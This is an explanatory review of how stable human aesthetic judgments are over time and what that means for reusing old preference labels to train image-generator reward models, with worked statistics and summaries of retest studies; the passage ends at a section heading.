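# How stable are human aesthetic judgments, and can old preference labels be safely reused?

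## What a preference label records and what gets stored

A preference label records one person's judgment of one or more items, and developers use it to train or test an AI system. For image generators, the label usually records which of two pictures made from the same written prompt a person picked as better. People do not always choose the same way twice, and their taste can change over months or years, but the stored label stays the same.

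Suppose a team has 200,000 such choices, collected nine months ago on pictures from the generator it had then, and wants to train on them again. Collecting new choices would be expensive. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook mainly about language models, puts a small contract for human preference data at roughly $500,000 and a typical delivery period at six weeks. Some developers reuse much older labels. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, trains an image generator on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices from 2023.

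*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes a dataset of more than 500,000 examples, logged from a web application where people compared images for their own prompts. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists what each record holds: the prompt, both images, the verdict, the names of the generators, a user number and a time. There is no field for the person's reasons or for what they had looked at just before. An analyst could rebuild some of that viewing history from the user numbers and times, but a team that kept only prompts, images and winners cannot recover it.

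### Scores and choices

A person makes an absolute judgment by judging one item on its own, or by comparing items with a standard they have in mind. Examples are a score from 1 to 5 and the verdict "both are bad". A person makes a relative judgment by choosing the better of two items side by side.

Ratings and choices each leave out some information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which uses labels for text rather than pictures, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out that a reader may prefer one of two responses even when both earn a 3 for helpfulness. A choice doesn't record how good either item is. As Lambert notes, the winner is only better than the item it was compared with, and both may be poor. Some labelling forms combine the two kinds of judgment. Wang and colleagues let annotators comparing two responses answer that neither was valid, which is an absolute judgment.

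A reward model learns from preference labels to score new outputs as people would. When the labels are scores from 1 to 5, developers usually fit the model by regression, training it to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the person's score. For yes-or-no verdicts on single images, they can use cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the recorded answer a lower probability. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) does this with labels that mark images as safe or unsafe.

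For choices, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two pictures. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. To fit the model, developers compute a penalty for each stored choice, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen picture. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all the choices.

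Lambert explains that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 5 to both, so that A has 7 and B has 6, leaves A's chance at 73%. If people later become stricter by the same amount about every picture, their old choices between pictures still hold, but their old scores from 1 to 5 are now too high.

The formula also assumes that how good an image looks doesn't depend on which image it is compared with. In the version that Su, Wang and colleagues give in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), the reward model scores each image separately against the prompt, and the formula then subtracts one score from the other. Developers go on to use the model to score single images, a step from relative to absolute that *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes as common among image reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score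 as an absolute measure.

### Labels, reward models and replay buffers

"Old preference data" can mean any of three things on a team's disks, and they age differently.

A human preference label records that a certain person chose, say, the left-hand picture on a certain day, and that remains true. But the label may no longer predict what people would choose now, and the pictures it refers to can become outdated.

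A reward model fitted to those labels is a fixed set of numerical weights. Su and colleagues describe two main uses for it, picking the best of several generated images and serving as the target in reinforcement learning, where a generator is trained to produce outputs that score higher. The reward model carries over every fault in the labels. It must also score images unlike the ones people labeled, without any new human judgments. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which deals with language models, calls a reward model "stale" when its training examples came from the generator before reinforcement learning and the generator's outputs have since changed. This can happen even if people's tastes stay the same.

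A single reward model can also combine labels from many dates, and the score it produces has no date attached. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a reward model to about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on Arena, a public site where users compare outputs of rival models.

A replay buffer stores earlier outputs, with their scores or labels, so that a training run can use them again. *ReFlow* (2026) describes the purpose, for reinforcement learning in general, as getting several updates from material that took a lot of resources to produce. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a replay buffer for an image generator in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. They keep the generator's samples, reuse them later in training, and get the rewards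 from automatic scorers. Replay buffers are still uncommon for language models. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods for these models use fresh outputs for a few steps and then discard them.

The outputs and scores stored in a buffer can both become outdated. The outputs come from an earlier state of the generator, and *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) removes any older than a set number of training steps. The scores may come from an earlier reward model, so *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for simulated robots, rescores everything in the buffer each time the reward model changes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does the same.

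Rescoring a buffer takes computing time but no people, and it brings the scores up to date only with the reward model. If that model was trained on choices people made nine months ago, the new scores are still based on those choices.

### Four reasons why an old label may mislead

Noise is variation between repeated judgments that reflects no lasting change in the person. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a work on American survey questions, Smith and Stephenson imagine a respondent whose honest answer about the ideal number of children is "five or six". If required to give one number, the respondent picks between them at random. Someone who likes two pictures equally and has to choose one is in the same position. Noise also comes from people pressing the wrong key.

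Random labeling errors make a preference look weaker without reversing it. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, but one label in ten, at random, names the wrong winner. A's recorded share drops to 68%, and the gap between the two items' fitted Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. With enough labels, the team will still see that people prefer A.

The context in which a person gave the label is harder to deal with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions instructions, culture and time pressure. The previous item or answer can also pull the current judgment towards it (assimilation) or push it away (contrast), an effect called serial dependence. Having seen or heard the item before may by itself change how much the person likes it, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect.

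Context errors can all bias labels in the same direction. If the instructions for the 200,000 choices stressed fine detail, every label may be biased towards detail, and another 200,000 collected under the same instructions would be just as biased. Smith and Stephenson make the general point that random error does not change an average score, whereas nonrandom error shifts it in a direction that nobody can predict without knowing how the error arises.

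Drift is a lasting change in what a person or group prefers, or in the standard they apply. Over nine months, people might tire of a glossy look, or come to expect legible lettering and mark a picture down for lacking it. A label that was right when the person gave it would then be wrong. Lambert states flatly in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling, and sees this as a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

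Image shift is the difference between the images people labelled and the images a reward model must now score. It can occur even if people's preferences have not changed. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the images in the second version of Pick-a-Pic came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, all released in 2022 or 2023. If malformed hands decided many of those comparisons, a reward model will have learned to penalize malformed hands, which is of little use when both new images have well-formed ones. Developers of language models face the same problem. Lambert reports that they work on the assumption that the best preference labels to train on are those for outputs of the current family of models.

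The remedy depends on which of these problems a team has. More labels help against noise, but bias from context requires a different labeling procedure. New labels on the old pictures can reveal drift, but they don't address image shift, which requires labels on new pictures.

### Why one repeat cannot tell noise from drift

An obvious check is to show the same people some of the old pairs again. Suppose they repeat their earlier choice on 80% of the pairs.

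The 80% agreement could occur even if nobody's taste had changed. If each person has a settled preference on every pair and records it correctly 89% of the time, both verdicts will be right on about 79% of pairs and both wrong on about 1%, so they will agree on about 80%. The same figure would result if people made no recording errors but had changed their minds about one pair in five. Labels from nine months ago are as accurate as new ones if recording errors explain all the disagreement, but a fifth of them are now wrong if changes in taste explain it.

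Smith and Stephenson describe the fundamental problem of asking the same question twice as telling measurement error from true change. They use "reliability" for the absence of measurement error and "stability" for the absence of true change. The first viewing further complicates the comparison because it makes the pictures familiar, and a person who remembers an old answer may repeat it, even if it was a mistake. To separate error from change, survey researchers ask the questions in three or more rounds or make an assumption about either error or change.

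### One person's taste and the average of many

Most reward models take no input identifying who is judging, so they learn something close to an average over everyone who supplied labels. Wang and colleagues average the labels even before training. For each task, they take the three ratings closest together and round their mean.

Averaged preference labels don't show whether people disagree with each other or whether each person's own choices vary. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a painted look and 40% always prefer a photographic one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of about 0.41 in favour of the painted look. It would fit the same gap if every person chose the painted look 60% of the time.

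The average preference can also change when no individual's does, for instance because a new batch of labellers includes more people who love photographs. It can also stay the same while individual preferences shift in opposite directions. The average matters most to a team training one generator for everybody, and it may be much steadier than individual preferences. A team that wants to suit each user has to account for each user's drift, which is possible when the records include user IDs. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these IDs to fit separate rewards for the 631 people with the most choices in Pick-a-Pic.

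### Measures of agreement

Test–retest agreement is how closely a person's second judgment of the same item matches the first. Saunders (1954), in *On the Stability of Psychological Measures*, named three visible signs of unstable scores: a change in their average, their spread, or the ranking of the items. The common measures of agreement differ in which of these changes they detect. If a person scores four pictures 2, 3, 4 and 5 in January and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in October, the ranking is the same, but the person has become one point stricter.

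The usual correlation coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 1, because correlation is not affected by a shift that applies equally to every item. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a medical review, describes correlation as inadequate for retests for this reason.

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts that are identical, which is zero in the example. It suits choices between two pictures better than ratings on a fine scale, but chance matches inflate it. Someone who chooses between two pictures by tossing a coin will match their earlier choices about half the time.

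Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If a person picks left and right equally often and repeats 80% of choices, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Percent agreement and kappa can therefore differ noticeably for the same data. When Ban and colleagues compared human and automatic sorting of 400 prompts into three classes, agreement was 77.8% and kappa was 0.66. Weighted kappa is used for ordered scales and penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. With the quadratic weights that Wang and colleagues use, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The January and October scores give a weighted kappa of 0.71.

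The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things being judged, with the rest treated as error. It has several versions. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* distinguishes absolute agreement, which can fall if scores rise or drop overall, from consistency, which depends on whether the relative positions hold. For the four pictures, absolute agreement is 0.77 and consistency is 1. The usual labels are poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that, so the choice of version alone can change the label. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which formula suits a retest.

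The intraclass correlation also depends on the set of pictures. If a person's scores vary by half a point from one rating to the next, the correlation will be high for pictures that range from very bad to very good, and low for pictures that are all fairly good.

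## When people rate the same pictures twice

When adults judge the same pictures twice, their two sets of judgments agree only moderately. The correlation is usually between 0.55 and 0.75, and the evidence does not show it falling steadily as the time between judgments grows. The studies used paintings, photographs, videos and simple shapes, not AI-generated images.

### Ranking pictures two weeks apart

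Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank four sets of eight prints from least to most favourite, judging each print relative to the others in its set. The sets were landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters. Two weeks later, the participants ranked the prints again, without having known that they would.

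The researchers counted how many places each picture had moved and averaged the result over the set. Graham, Stockinger and Leder (2013), who used the same measure in *An Island of Stability*, explain that this average is 0 if the order stays the same and 4 if it reverses completely, because the pictures then move 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 places. Pugach and colleagues subtracted the average from 4, so a higher score means more stability. Their average score of 2.56 therefore means that pictures moved 1.44 places on average. Random ranking would give about 2.63 places, so the pictures moved a little over half as far as they would have by chance.

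Preference labels are more often choices between two pictures than rankings, but a ranking of eight pictures implies a choice for each of the 28 possible pairs. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses one of those choices and adds at most two places to the total movement. The total here averages 11.5 places, so people reversed at least 5.8 choices on average, or 21%. With this much movement, they could have reversed at most about 41%. If the same people had seen the pictures two at a time and chosen as their rankings imply, they would have repeated between 59% and 79% of their choices.

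The kind of picture made little difference, with average movement ranging from 1.35 places for landscape paintings to 1.53 for landscape photographs. Age mattered more. Before the second ranking, people took a memory test in which they picked the picture they had seen before from a pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Age group | People | Average places moved | Pictures recognised |
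|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 | 76% |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 | 97% |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 | 95% |
| 20–22 (undergraduates) | 16 | 1.07 | 94% |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 | 96% |
| Older adults (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 | 76% |

Every group was more stable than chance would predict. The youngest children were less stable than the older children, the adolescents and both groups of younger adults. The older adults were less stable than the adolescents and younger adults. Pugach and colleagues suggest that adults in their prime are better at keeping to a rule of thumb about what they like, which they link to "cognitive control". They did not measure cognitive control, and they compared different people at each age instead of following the same people over time.

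The decline in old age is also less certain than it looks. All the older adults came from an earlier study in Vienna, while the other groups lived in or near Geneva, New York. In *Aesthetic Preference for Negatively-Valenced Artworks Remains Stable in Pathological Aging*, Kliem, Forster and Leder (2022) gave 15 healthy people, averaging 84 years old, the same task with different paintings. Their pictures moved only 1.10 to 1.32 places, about as little as those of the Americans over 30. For a team whose labellers are mostly working-age adults, the relevant figures are probably the 1.07 and 1.21.

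Pugach and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the paintings with the same person's ranking of the matching photographs. The rankings differed by about 1.8 to 2.0 places for landscapes. For portraits they differed by about 2.4 places, which is close to chance, so whether someone liked a painting of a sitter barely predicted whether they would like the photograph. The researchers suggest that this comparison could serve as a retest free of memory, but that seems doubtful because a painting and a photograph differ in colour, light and much else. The result does suggest that people's liking depends heavily on how a picture renders its subject. A person's old label on one generator's castle may therefore be a poor guide to what they would think of another generator's.

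### A correlation that does not fit

Pugach and colleagues also calculated Spearman's correlation to make their results comparable with other work. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The mean was 0.27, which looks much too low for pictures that moved only 1.44 places.

For eight pictures without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 84

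where d is the number of places a picture moved. Because the formula squares each move, one long jump lowers the correlation more than several short ones. An average movement of 1.5 places can come from four pictures moving two places and four moving one, which gives 0.76. It can also come from two pictures six places apart trading positions while the other six stay put, which gives 0.14. So 0.27 is possible for one person with an odd pattern of changes.

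The reported correlation is hard to explain as an average over 76 people whose pictures moved an average of 1.44 places. If some people had repeated their rankings exactly and the rest had ranked at random, in whatever mixture gives that average movement, the mean correlation would still be about 0.45. Ordinary small changes would give a higher figure. *Stability of Art Preference in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Halpern and O'Connor, 2013) describes a patient whose paintings moved 1.75 places on average. None moved more than three places, and the favourite and least favourite stayed the same, so the patient's correlation was between 0.55 and 0.60. The people in the lifespan study moved their pictures less than this patient did.

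The correlations also conflict with the paper's main finding. Their average absolute value was 0.35, and random orderings of eight pictures would give about 0.30, which suggests people ranked almost at random. But the number of places pictures moved between rankings shows that every age group was clearly more consistent than chance.

The 1.44 is the figure to rely on, because the chance value that Pugach and colleagues found by simulation matches the exact value, and other studies that counted places moved found similar amounts of movement in healthy adults. Pugach and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which may come from an error in calculating the correlations. A mean correlation of around 0.6 would fit the movement much better.

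### Scores given twice within two weeks

*XPASS-VIS* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of repeated judgments. Its annotators, mostly Japanese and Chinese and with little training in art, gave each item an absolute score from 1 (highly unaesthetic) to 7 (highly aesthetic). Each person scored roughly 230 artworks, 210 fashion photographs and 210 one-minute videos of walks through landscapes. The work took about 15 hours, which they could spread over two weeks. Twelve items in each category appeared twice, so the two scores could be up to two weeks apart.

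The two scores correlated at 0.57 for art, 0.58 for fashion and 0.59 for landscapes, and differed on average by 0.80, 0.75 and 0.71 points. If the differences follow a bell curve and people used the scale equally widely both times, two unrelated scores for art would have differed by about 1.2 points on average. Someone's earlier score for art therefore predicted their later one with about a third less error than an unrelated score would have.

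Hayashi and colleagues excluded 16 of their 145 annotators from these results for unusually large differences between repeated scores, giving nearly everything the same score, or answering too quickly. Removing inconsistent annotators raises the group's average self-agreement, so the figures are a better guide to labelling teams that screen their annotators than to people in general.

Rankings and scores seem about equally stable if the doubtful 0.27 is set aside. Correlations were 0.57 to 0.59 for scores and roughly 0.6 for rankings. This is consistent with what Pugach and colleagues expected. They chose rankings because they thought ratings were more prone to bias, but they expected other methods to show similar stability. The comparison is loose because the pictures and people also differed.

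### Faces, shapes and videos

Pugach and colleagues review several other earlier retests. Hönekopp (2006) had university students rate the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, and found a correlation of 0.74. McManus (1980) had people choose between pairs of rectangles with different proportions. He reported rather strong consistency over about two years, but he retested only four adults and gave the test somewhat differently each time. McManus and colleagues later retested nine adults on geometric shapes after about five months and found average correlations of 0.6 to 0.7.

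In *Effects of Image Features and Personal Traits on Within- and Across-Participant Visual...* (Wu, Yan and Huang, 2023), 43 adults without art training scored 598 pictures from 1 to 7 on two consecutive days. They were less consistent on complex or abstract pictures. Their personal traits did not predict how consistent they were.

Other comparisons within a single study show smaller differences between kinds of picture. The three correlations from Hayashi and colleagues are almost equal, and Kliem and colleagues found no significant difference in how stable healthy people's judgments were for positive, neutral and negative paintings. The higher figure for faces may be due to the faces themselves, to the students who judged them, or to a wide range of attractiveness in the set, which would raise the correlation.

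*Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* (Isik and Vessel, 2019) has the shortest gap between viewings, about 15 minutes. Fifty people watched 30-second videos of dance and landscapes twice. Half of them turned a dial throughout both viewings to record how much they were enjoying each video. The two recordings of a video correlated at 0.65 on average for dance and 0.69 for landscapes. These correlations are across moments within a video, not across different pictures, and a slow-moving dial can inflate them.

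Everyone also gave each video an overall rating. Isik and Vessel compare these ratings using a distance-based score that runs from −1 for the largest possible difference to 1 for identical ratings. The score ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. It is not a correlation, so it is not directly comparable to the 0.74 for faces. If the score is linear, the two ratings typically differed by about 15% of the length of the scale. Hayashi and colleagues found average differences of 12% to 13% of the length of their scale over as much as two weeks. The two calculations treat large differences differently, but these results show no sign that people agree with themselves much better after 15 minutes than after several days.

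Isik and Vessel also found that some people were much more consistent than others. People whose dial recordings differed more between viewings also tended to differ more in their overall ratings. The two kinds of consistency correlated at 0.88 for dance and 0.74 for landscapes. Wu and colleagues could not predict consistency from personal traits, so a team looking for inconsistent labellers would probably learn more from repeating a few items than from a questionnaire.

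### Does agreement fall with time?

Each of these studies compares only two judgments of an item, which is not enough to separate noise from drift. Comparing results across different gaps between judgments can help. If noise causes all the disagreement, people should agree with themselves no more after an hour than after a year. Drift would make agreement fall as the gap grows.

| Study | Gap | Items | How people answered | Agreement |
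|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isik and Vessel | About 15 minutes | Dance and landscape videos | Dial turned during the video | 0.65–0.69, within each video |
| Hönekopp | 1 week | Faces | Ratings | 0.74 |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Up to 2 weeks | Art, fashion, landscapes | Scores from 1 to 7 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Pugach and colleagues | 2 weeks | Landscapes and portraits | Rankings of eight | 1.44 places moved; correlation probably near 0.6 |
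| McManus and colleagues | About 5 months | Geometric shapes | Preferences among shapes | 0.6–0.7 |
| McManus | About 2 years | Rectangles | Choices between pairs | "Rather strong", in four people |

Agreement in the table does not clearly decline as the time between ratings increases. It is already modest within two weeks, and the five-month figure is no lower than the others. Pugach and colleagues conclude that reliability "falls off rapidly over the scale of days", but they rely on the mean correlation of 0.27. If that is replaced with a value near 0.6, most of the decline disappears.

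One older study suggests that consistency may decline somewhat over a week. According to Pugach and colleagues, Sadacca found that high-school students were often more consistent across different tasks in one session than on the same task repeated within a week. The students had problems with motivation, which may have affected the results.

Much of the early disagreement is probably noise from near-ties, where someone likes two pictures about equally. Difficulty with arranging the cards explains little of it. Halpern and O'Connor had patients and healthy adults order drawings of everyday objects by their real size, then do it again two weeks later. The drawings moved only 0.26 places on average, compared with 1.73 for art. However, the size task contains few near-ties, since a truck is obviously bigger than a key.

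None of this rules out drift over months. The longest gaps come from a handful of people judging plain shapes, and the studies of art and photographs in the table stop at two weeks. A clear answer would need the same people to judge the same pictures after both short and long gaps. If errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, then

observed correlation = reliability × stability

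where reliability is what a retest would show if nobody's taste had changed, and stability is the correlation between people's lasting preferences at the two times. Suppose a retest after one day gives 0.65 and a retest after nine months gives 0.52. Treating the one-day figure as the reliability, stability over nine months is 0.52 / 0.65, or 0.80. A team that saw only the 0.52 could easily think that most of its labels had gone out of date. Remembered answers may make the one-day figure somewhat too high, and the drift would then look larger than it is.

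### Keeping a preference without remembering the picture

Researchers can check how much of the agreement comes from memory by studying people with dementia. Halpern, Ly and colleagues (2008), in *I Know What I Like*, found that people with Alzheimer's disease had no explicit memory of the paintings they were shown, but their preferences were about as stable over two weeks as those of people without the disease.

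Graham and colleagues repeated the test with 18 patients, including seven with severe Alzheimer's disease, and 15 healthy older adults. On the memory test, the patients were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the healthy group scored 76%. Yet the patients' rankings were far from random. Their landscape paintings moved 1.53 places, compared with 1.75 in the healthy group. The groups did not differ significantly on landscape paintings, landscape photographs or painted portraits.

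Photographs of faces were the exception, at 2.17 places for the patients and 1.55 for the healthy group. This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.019), but it would not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 commonly used for four such comparisons. Graham and colleagues suggest that a face may make patients feel they should know the person, and that this interferes with judging the picture.

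Frontotemporal dementia affects language and social behaviour more than memory. Halpern and O'Connor found that when nine patients with this condition ranked the same paintings twice, the paintings moved an average of 1.75 to 2.06 places, depending on the style of art. In the healthy comparison group they moved 1.42 to 1.92 places, and the groups did not differ significantly.

A real difference could go unnoticed in groups this small, and Kliem and colleagues did find one. For paintings with negative emotional content, the rankings of their 15 patients with Alzheimer's disease were as stable as those of healthy people of the same age, shifting by 1.11 places against 1.10. The patients' rankings shifted more than the healthy group's for positive paintings (1.68 places against 1.20) and for neutral ones (2.27 against 1.32), where the patients were not far from random ranking. The idea that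 dementia leaves artistic preferences intact is therefore too strong.

People can repeat a preference for a picture they cannot recognise, so test–retest agreement does not come only from remembered answers. Memory may still add to it in healthy people. In the study by Pugach and colleagues, people who recognised more pictures also had more stable rankings, and differences in memory could account for about 24% of the differences in stability. But age may explain this link, because the youngest and oldest people scored lowest on both measures. When painted portraits were analysed separately, there was no link.

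### Shared and private taste

Repeated ratings can also show how much of a person's preference is theirs alone. If Ana gives a painting 6 and most people give it 3, we can't tell from one score whether she has unusual taste or just happened to rate it high that day. If she gives it 6 again the next week, unusual taste becomes more likely. Researchers use "shared taste" for the part of a preference that people have in common, and "private taste" for the part that one person repeats but others don't share.

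People agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with other people's. For art, Hayashi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between one annotator's two scores, but an intraclass correlation of 0.24 between annotators. The intraclass correlation is 0.23 for landscapes and 0.19 for fashion. Dividing 0.24 by 0.57 suggests that roughly two fifths of people's repeatable preferences in art are shared. The true fraction may be larger, because differences in how harshly annotators score everything also lower the 0.24 figure.

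The balance between shared and private taste depends on the subject of the picture. Isik and Vessel cite earlier work on still images that correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlations were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. For their own videos, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.54, and private taste accounted for more of the repeatable variation than shared taste did. By these figures, one person's label is a fair guide to other people's opinions of a face in a portrait photograph but a poor one for a painting.

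Noise limits how well any model can predict an individual's scores. If lasting preferences explain 57% of the variation in someone's scores for art, then even a perfect model of those preferences would correlate at only about 0.75 with the scores (the square root of 0.57). The best personalised model that Hayashi and colleagues tested reached a correlation of 0.54 for art, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicts the same scores for everybody. A better model could therefore still learn a good deal more about private taste.

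### Why an average is steadier than one person

The average score of many people can be steady even when each person's own scores are not. With an intraclass correlation of 0.24, differences between artworks account for 24% of the variation in single scores for art. Private taste, general harshness or leniency, and noise make up the other 76%. Averaging over k people leaves the shared part as it is and divides the rest by k:

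reliability of the average = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.76 / k)

For 20 people this is 0.24 / 0.278, or 0.86. The calculation is equivalent to the Spearman–Brown formula, usually written as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rater. If two separate groups of 20 people from the same population scored the same artworks, their average scores would correlate at about 0.86.

| Raters per artwork | Reliability of the average |
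|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

The first few raters increase reliability the most. Hayashi and colleagues have about 13 scores per artwork, which gives a reliability of 0.81. The same formula gives 0.82 for 20 people judging fashion, because people agree less about fashion.

A team that wants one reward model for everybody can therefore still get a dependable estimate of average taste from old labels that are individually unreliable. If each pair of images has only one label, the reward model has to average across similar pairs, and how well this works depends on whether it treats the right pairs as similar. Old labels are less useful to a team that wants to suit individual users, because averaging over people removes personal taste along with the noise, so that team needs many labels from each user.

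The formula assumes that people depart from the shared view independently, so that their differences tend to cancel out, but a change that affects everyone does not cancel out. If people get tired of glossy pictures between January and October and all rate them one point lower, the average for a glossy picture also falls by one point, however many people rate it.

Reliability can stay high despite such a change. The October raters could agree with each other as well as the January raters did, with a reliability of 0.86 in both months, even though the glossy pictures fell in the ranking.

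## When people label the same AI outputs twice

Researchers have seldom asked people to label the same AI-generated output twice. In the project most similar to reusing old image labels, one person scored the same AI-generated pictures twice, six months apart. Most other repeat labeling involves text.

### One rater after six months

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) is about how image generators portray disabled people. A lead from each of three disability organisations scored AI-generated images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on how well they showed the community as it wishes to be seen. The researchers then trained a model on each lead's scores.

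The lead for a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments scored some of the images again six months later. The two sets of scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, and most changes were to the next score up or down.

This version of kappa equals the correlation when scores have the same average and spread on both occasions. The lead's scores had broadly similar distributions in the two rounds, so the kappa of 0.54 is roughly comparable to the correlations of 0.57 to 0.59 that Hayashi and colleagues found within two weeks. One person's scores can't establish a trend, but there is no sign here that agreement between the rounds fell sharply over half a year.

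A kappa of 0.54 can still mean that most scores changed. If the distribution is the same both times, then

average squared change = 2 × variance × (1 − kappa)

If the lead's scores had a variance of 1, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the average squared change would be 0.92. If the scores of 10% of the images changed by two points, another 52% must have changed by one point, and the remaining 38% stayed the same.

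### Better judgment or noise?

The researchers concluded from examples of changed scores that the lead's judgment had become more refined. Several scores fell, apparently because the lead noticed errors they had missed before, such as a blindfold on a blind person or a cane used in the wrong setting. In one example the score rose. The researchers suggest that the lead had learned to look more critically and had more energy for each image because the second round was shorter.

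This is convincing for some of the images. A blindfold is either in the picture or not, so a high score from someone who overlooked it was a mistake from the start. Overlooking a flaw makes a score too high, so labels from hurried raters may be too generous as well as noisy.

But noise could produce much of the same pattern. An image that gets an unusually high score partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time, and someone looking for a reason can usually find a flaw in it. If the lead had become much stricter, scores should also have fallen across the whole set, but the two distributions were broadly alike. The researchers attributed the small differences between them to "inherent stochasticity", or noise. The changes probably came from both noise and a shift in the lead's standards.

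A third round of scoring would help explain the changes. If they were only noise, the new scores should match the first two sets equally well. If the lead had learned something lasting, the new scores should match the second set better.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. The annotators may have learned to judge the texts more alike, but the 250 texts included some on which they had first disagreed by more than 50 points. Extreme disagreements are partly due to chance, so the scores on those texts would have moved closer together even without learning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) is better designed to test for learning, because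 annotators label the same texts before and after their main work, and the researchers measure agreement both within and between annotators.

The Kenyan result is also limited because it comes from one person and the question was about representation, not beauty. The lead might give a high score to a clumsy picture of a blind student if it showed the student working alongside sighted classmates. The lead had also spent three months consulting more than 50 members of the community about what such pictures should show. Someone with a clear standard like this may be more consistent than a labeller who picks the nicer picture.

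Even so, the repeat gave the researchers a better standard for judging their model. On new images, the model's scores agreed with the lead's at a weighted kappa of only 0.24. That looks very poor compared with perfect agreement, but it is a little under half of the lead's agreement with themselves.

The only other figure for repeat judgments of AI-generated images comes from *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), in which three evaluators judged which of two generators' images were more negative. Each evaluator saw three items twice, and they gave the same answer on eight of the nine repeats, or 89%. With so few repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%.

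### Repeated choices between text answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember things about their users, includes repeated relative judgments, though of text. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. A language model had written one answer using the participant's personal memories and the other without them. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

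Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The ranges treat the 75 choices as independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the choices came from only ten people, some of whom may be much more consistent than others. The difference between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain, because a gap at least this big would appear about one time in six even if strength made no difference.

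The 68.0% is not directly comparable to a repeat rate for forced choices. In all 75 pairs, the participant had first preferred one answer but could choose "about the same" on the repeat, which counted as a mismatch. People called 18% of pairs ties in the study's main data. If they did so equally often on the repeat, 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches were ties and 10 or 11 were reversals. Someone answering at random, with the same share of ties, would match their first choice 41% of the time.

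The researchers decided that slight preferences were too inconsistent to use for testing. They dropped these and the ties, leaving 291 clear preferences out of 821 usable judgments. Their reward model predicted 72.8% of those choices correctly, close to the 73.9% that people repeated. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore probably due to noise in the labels.

Dropping the slight preferences makes a test cleaner, but the result then applies only to the clearer cases. A model could do well on those and still be useless for choosing between two good answers. Slight preferences in this sample repeated more often than random answers would, so they probably carry some information, and a team with enough of them could benefit from keeping them for training.

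### Conflicting scores on similar prompts

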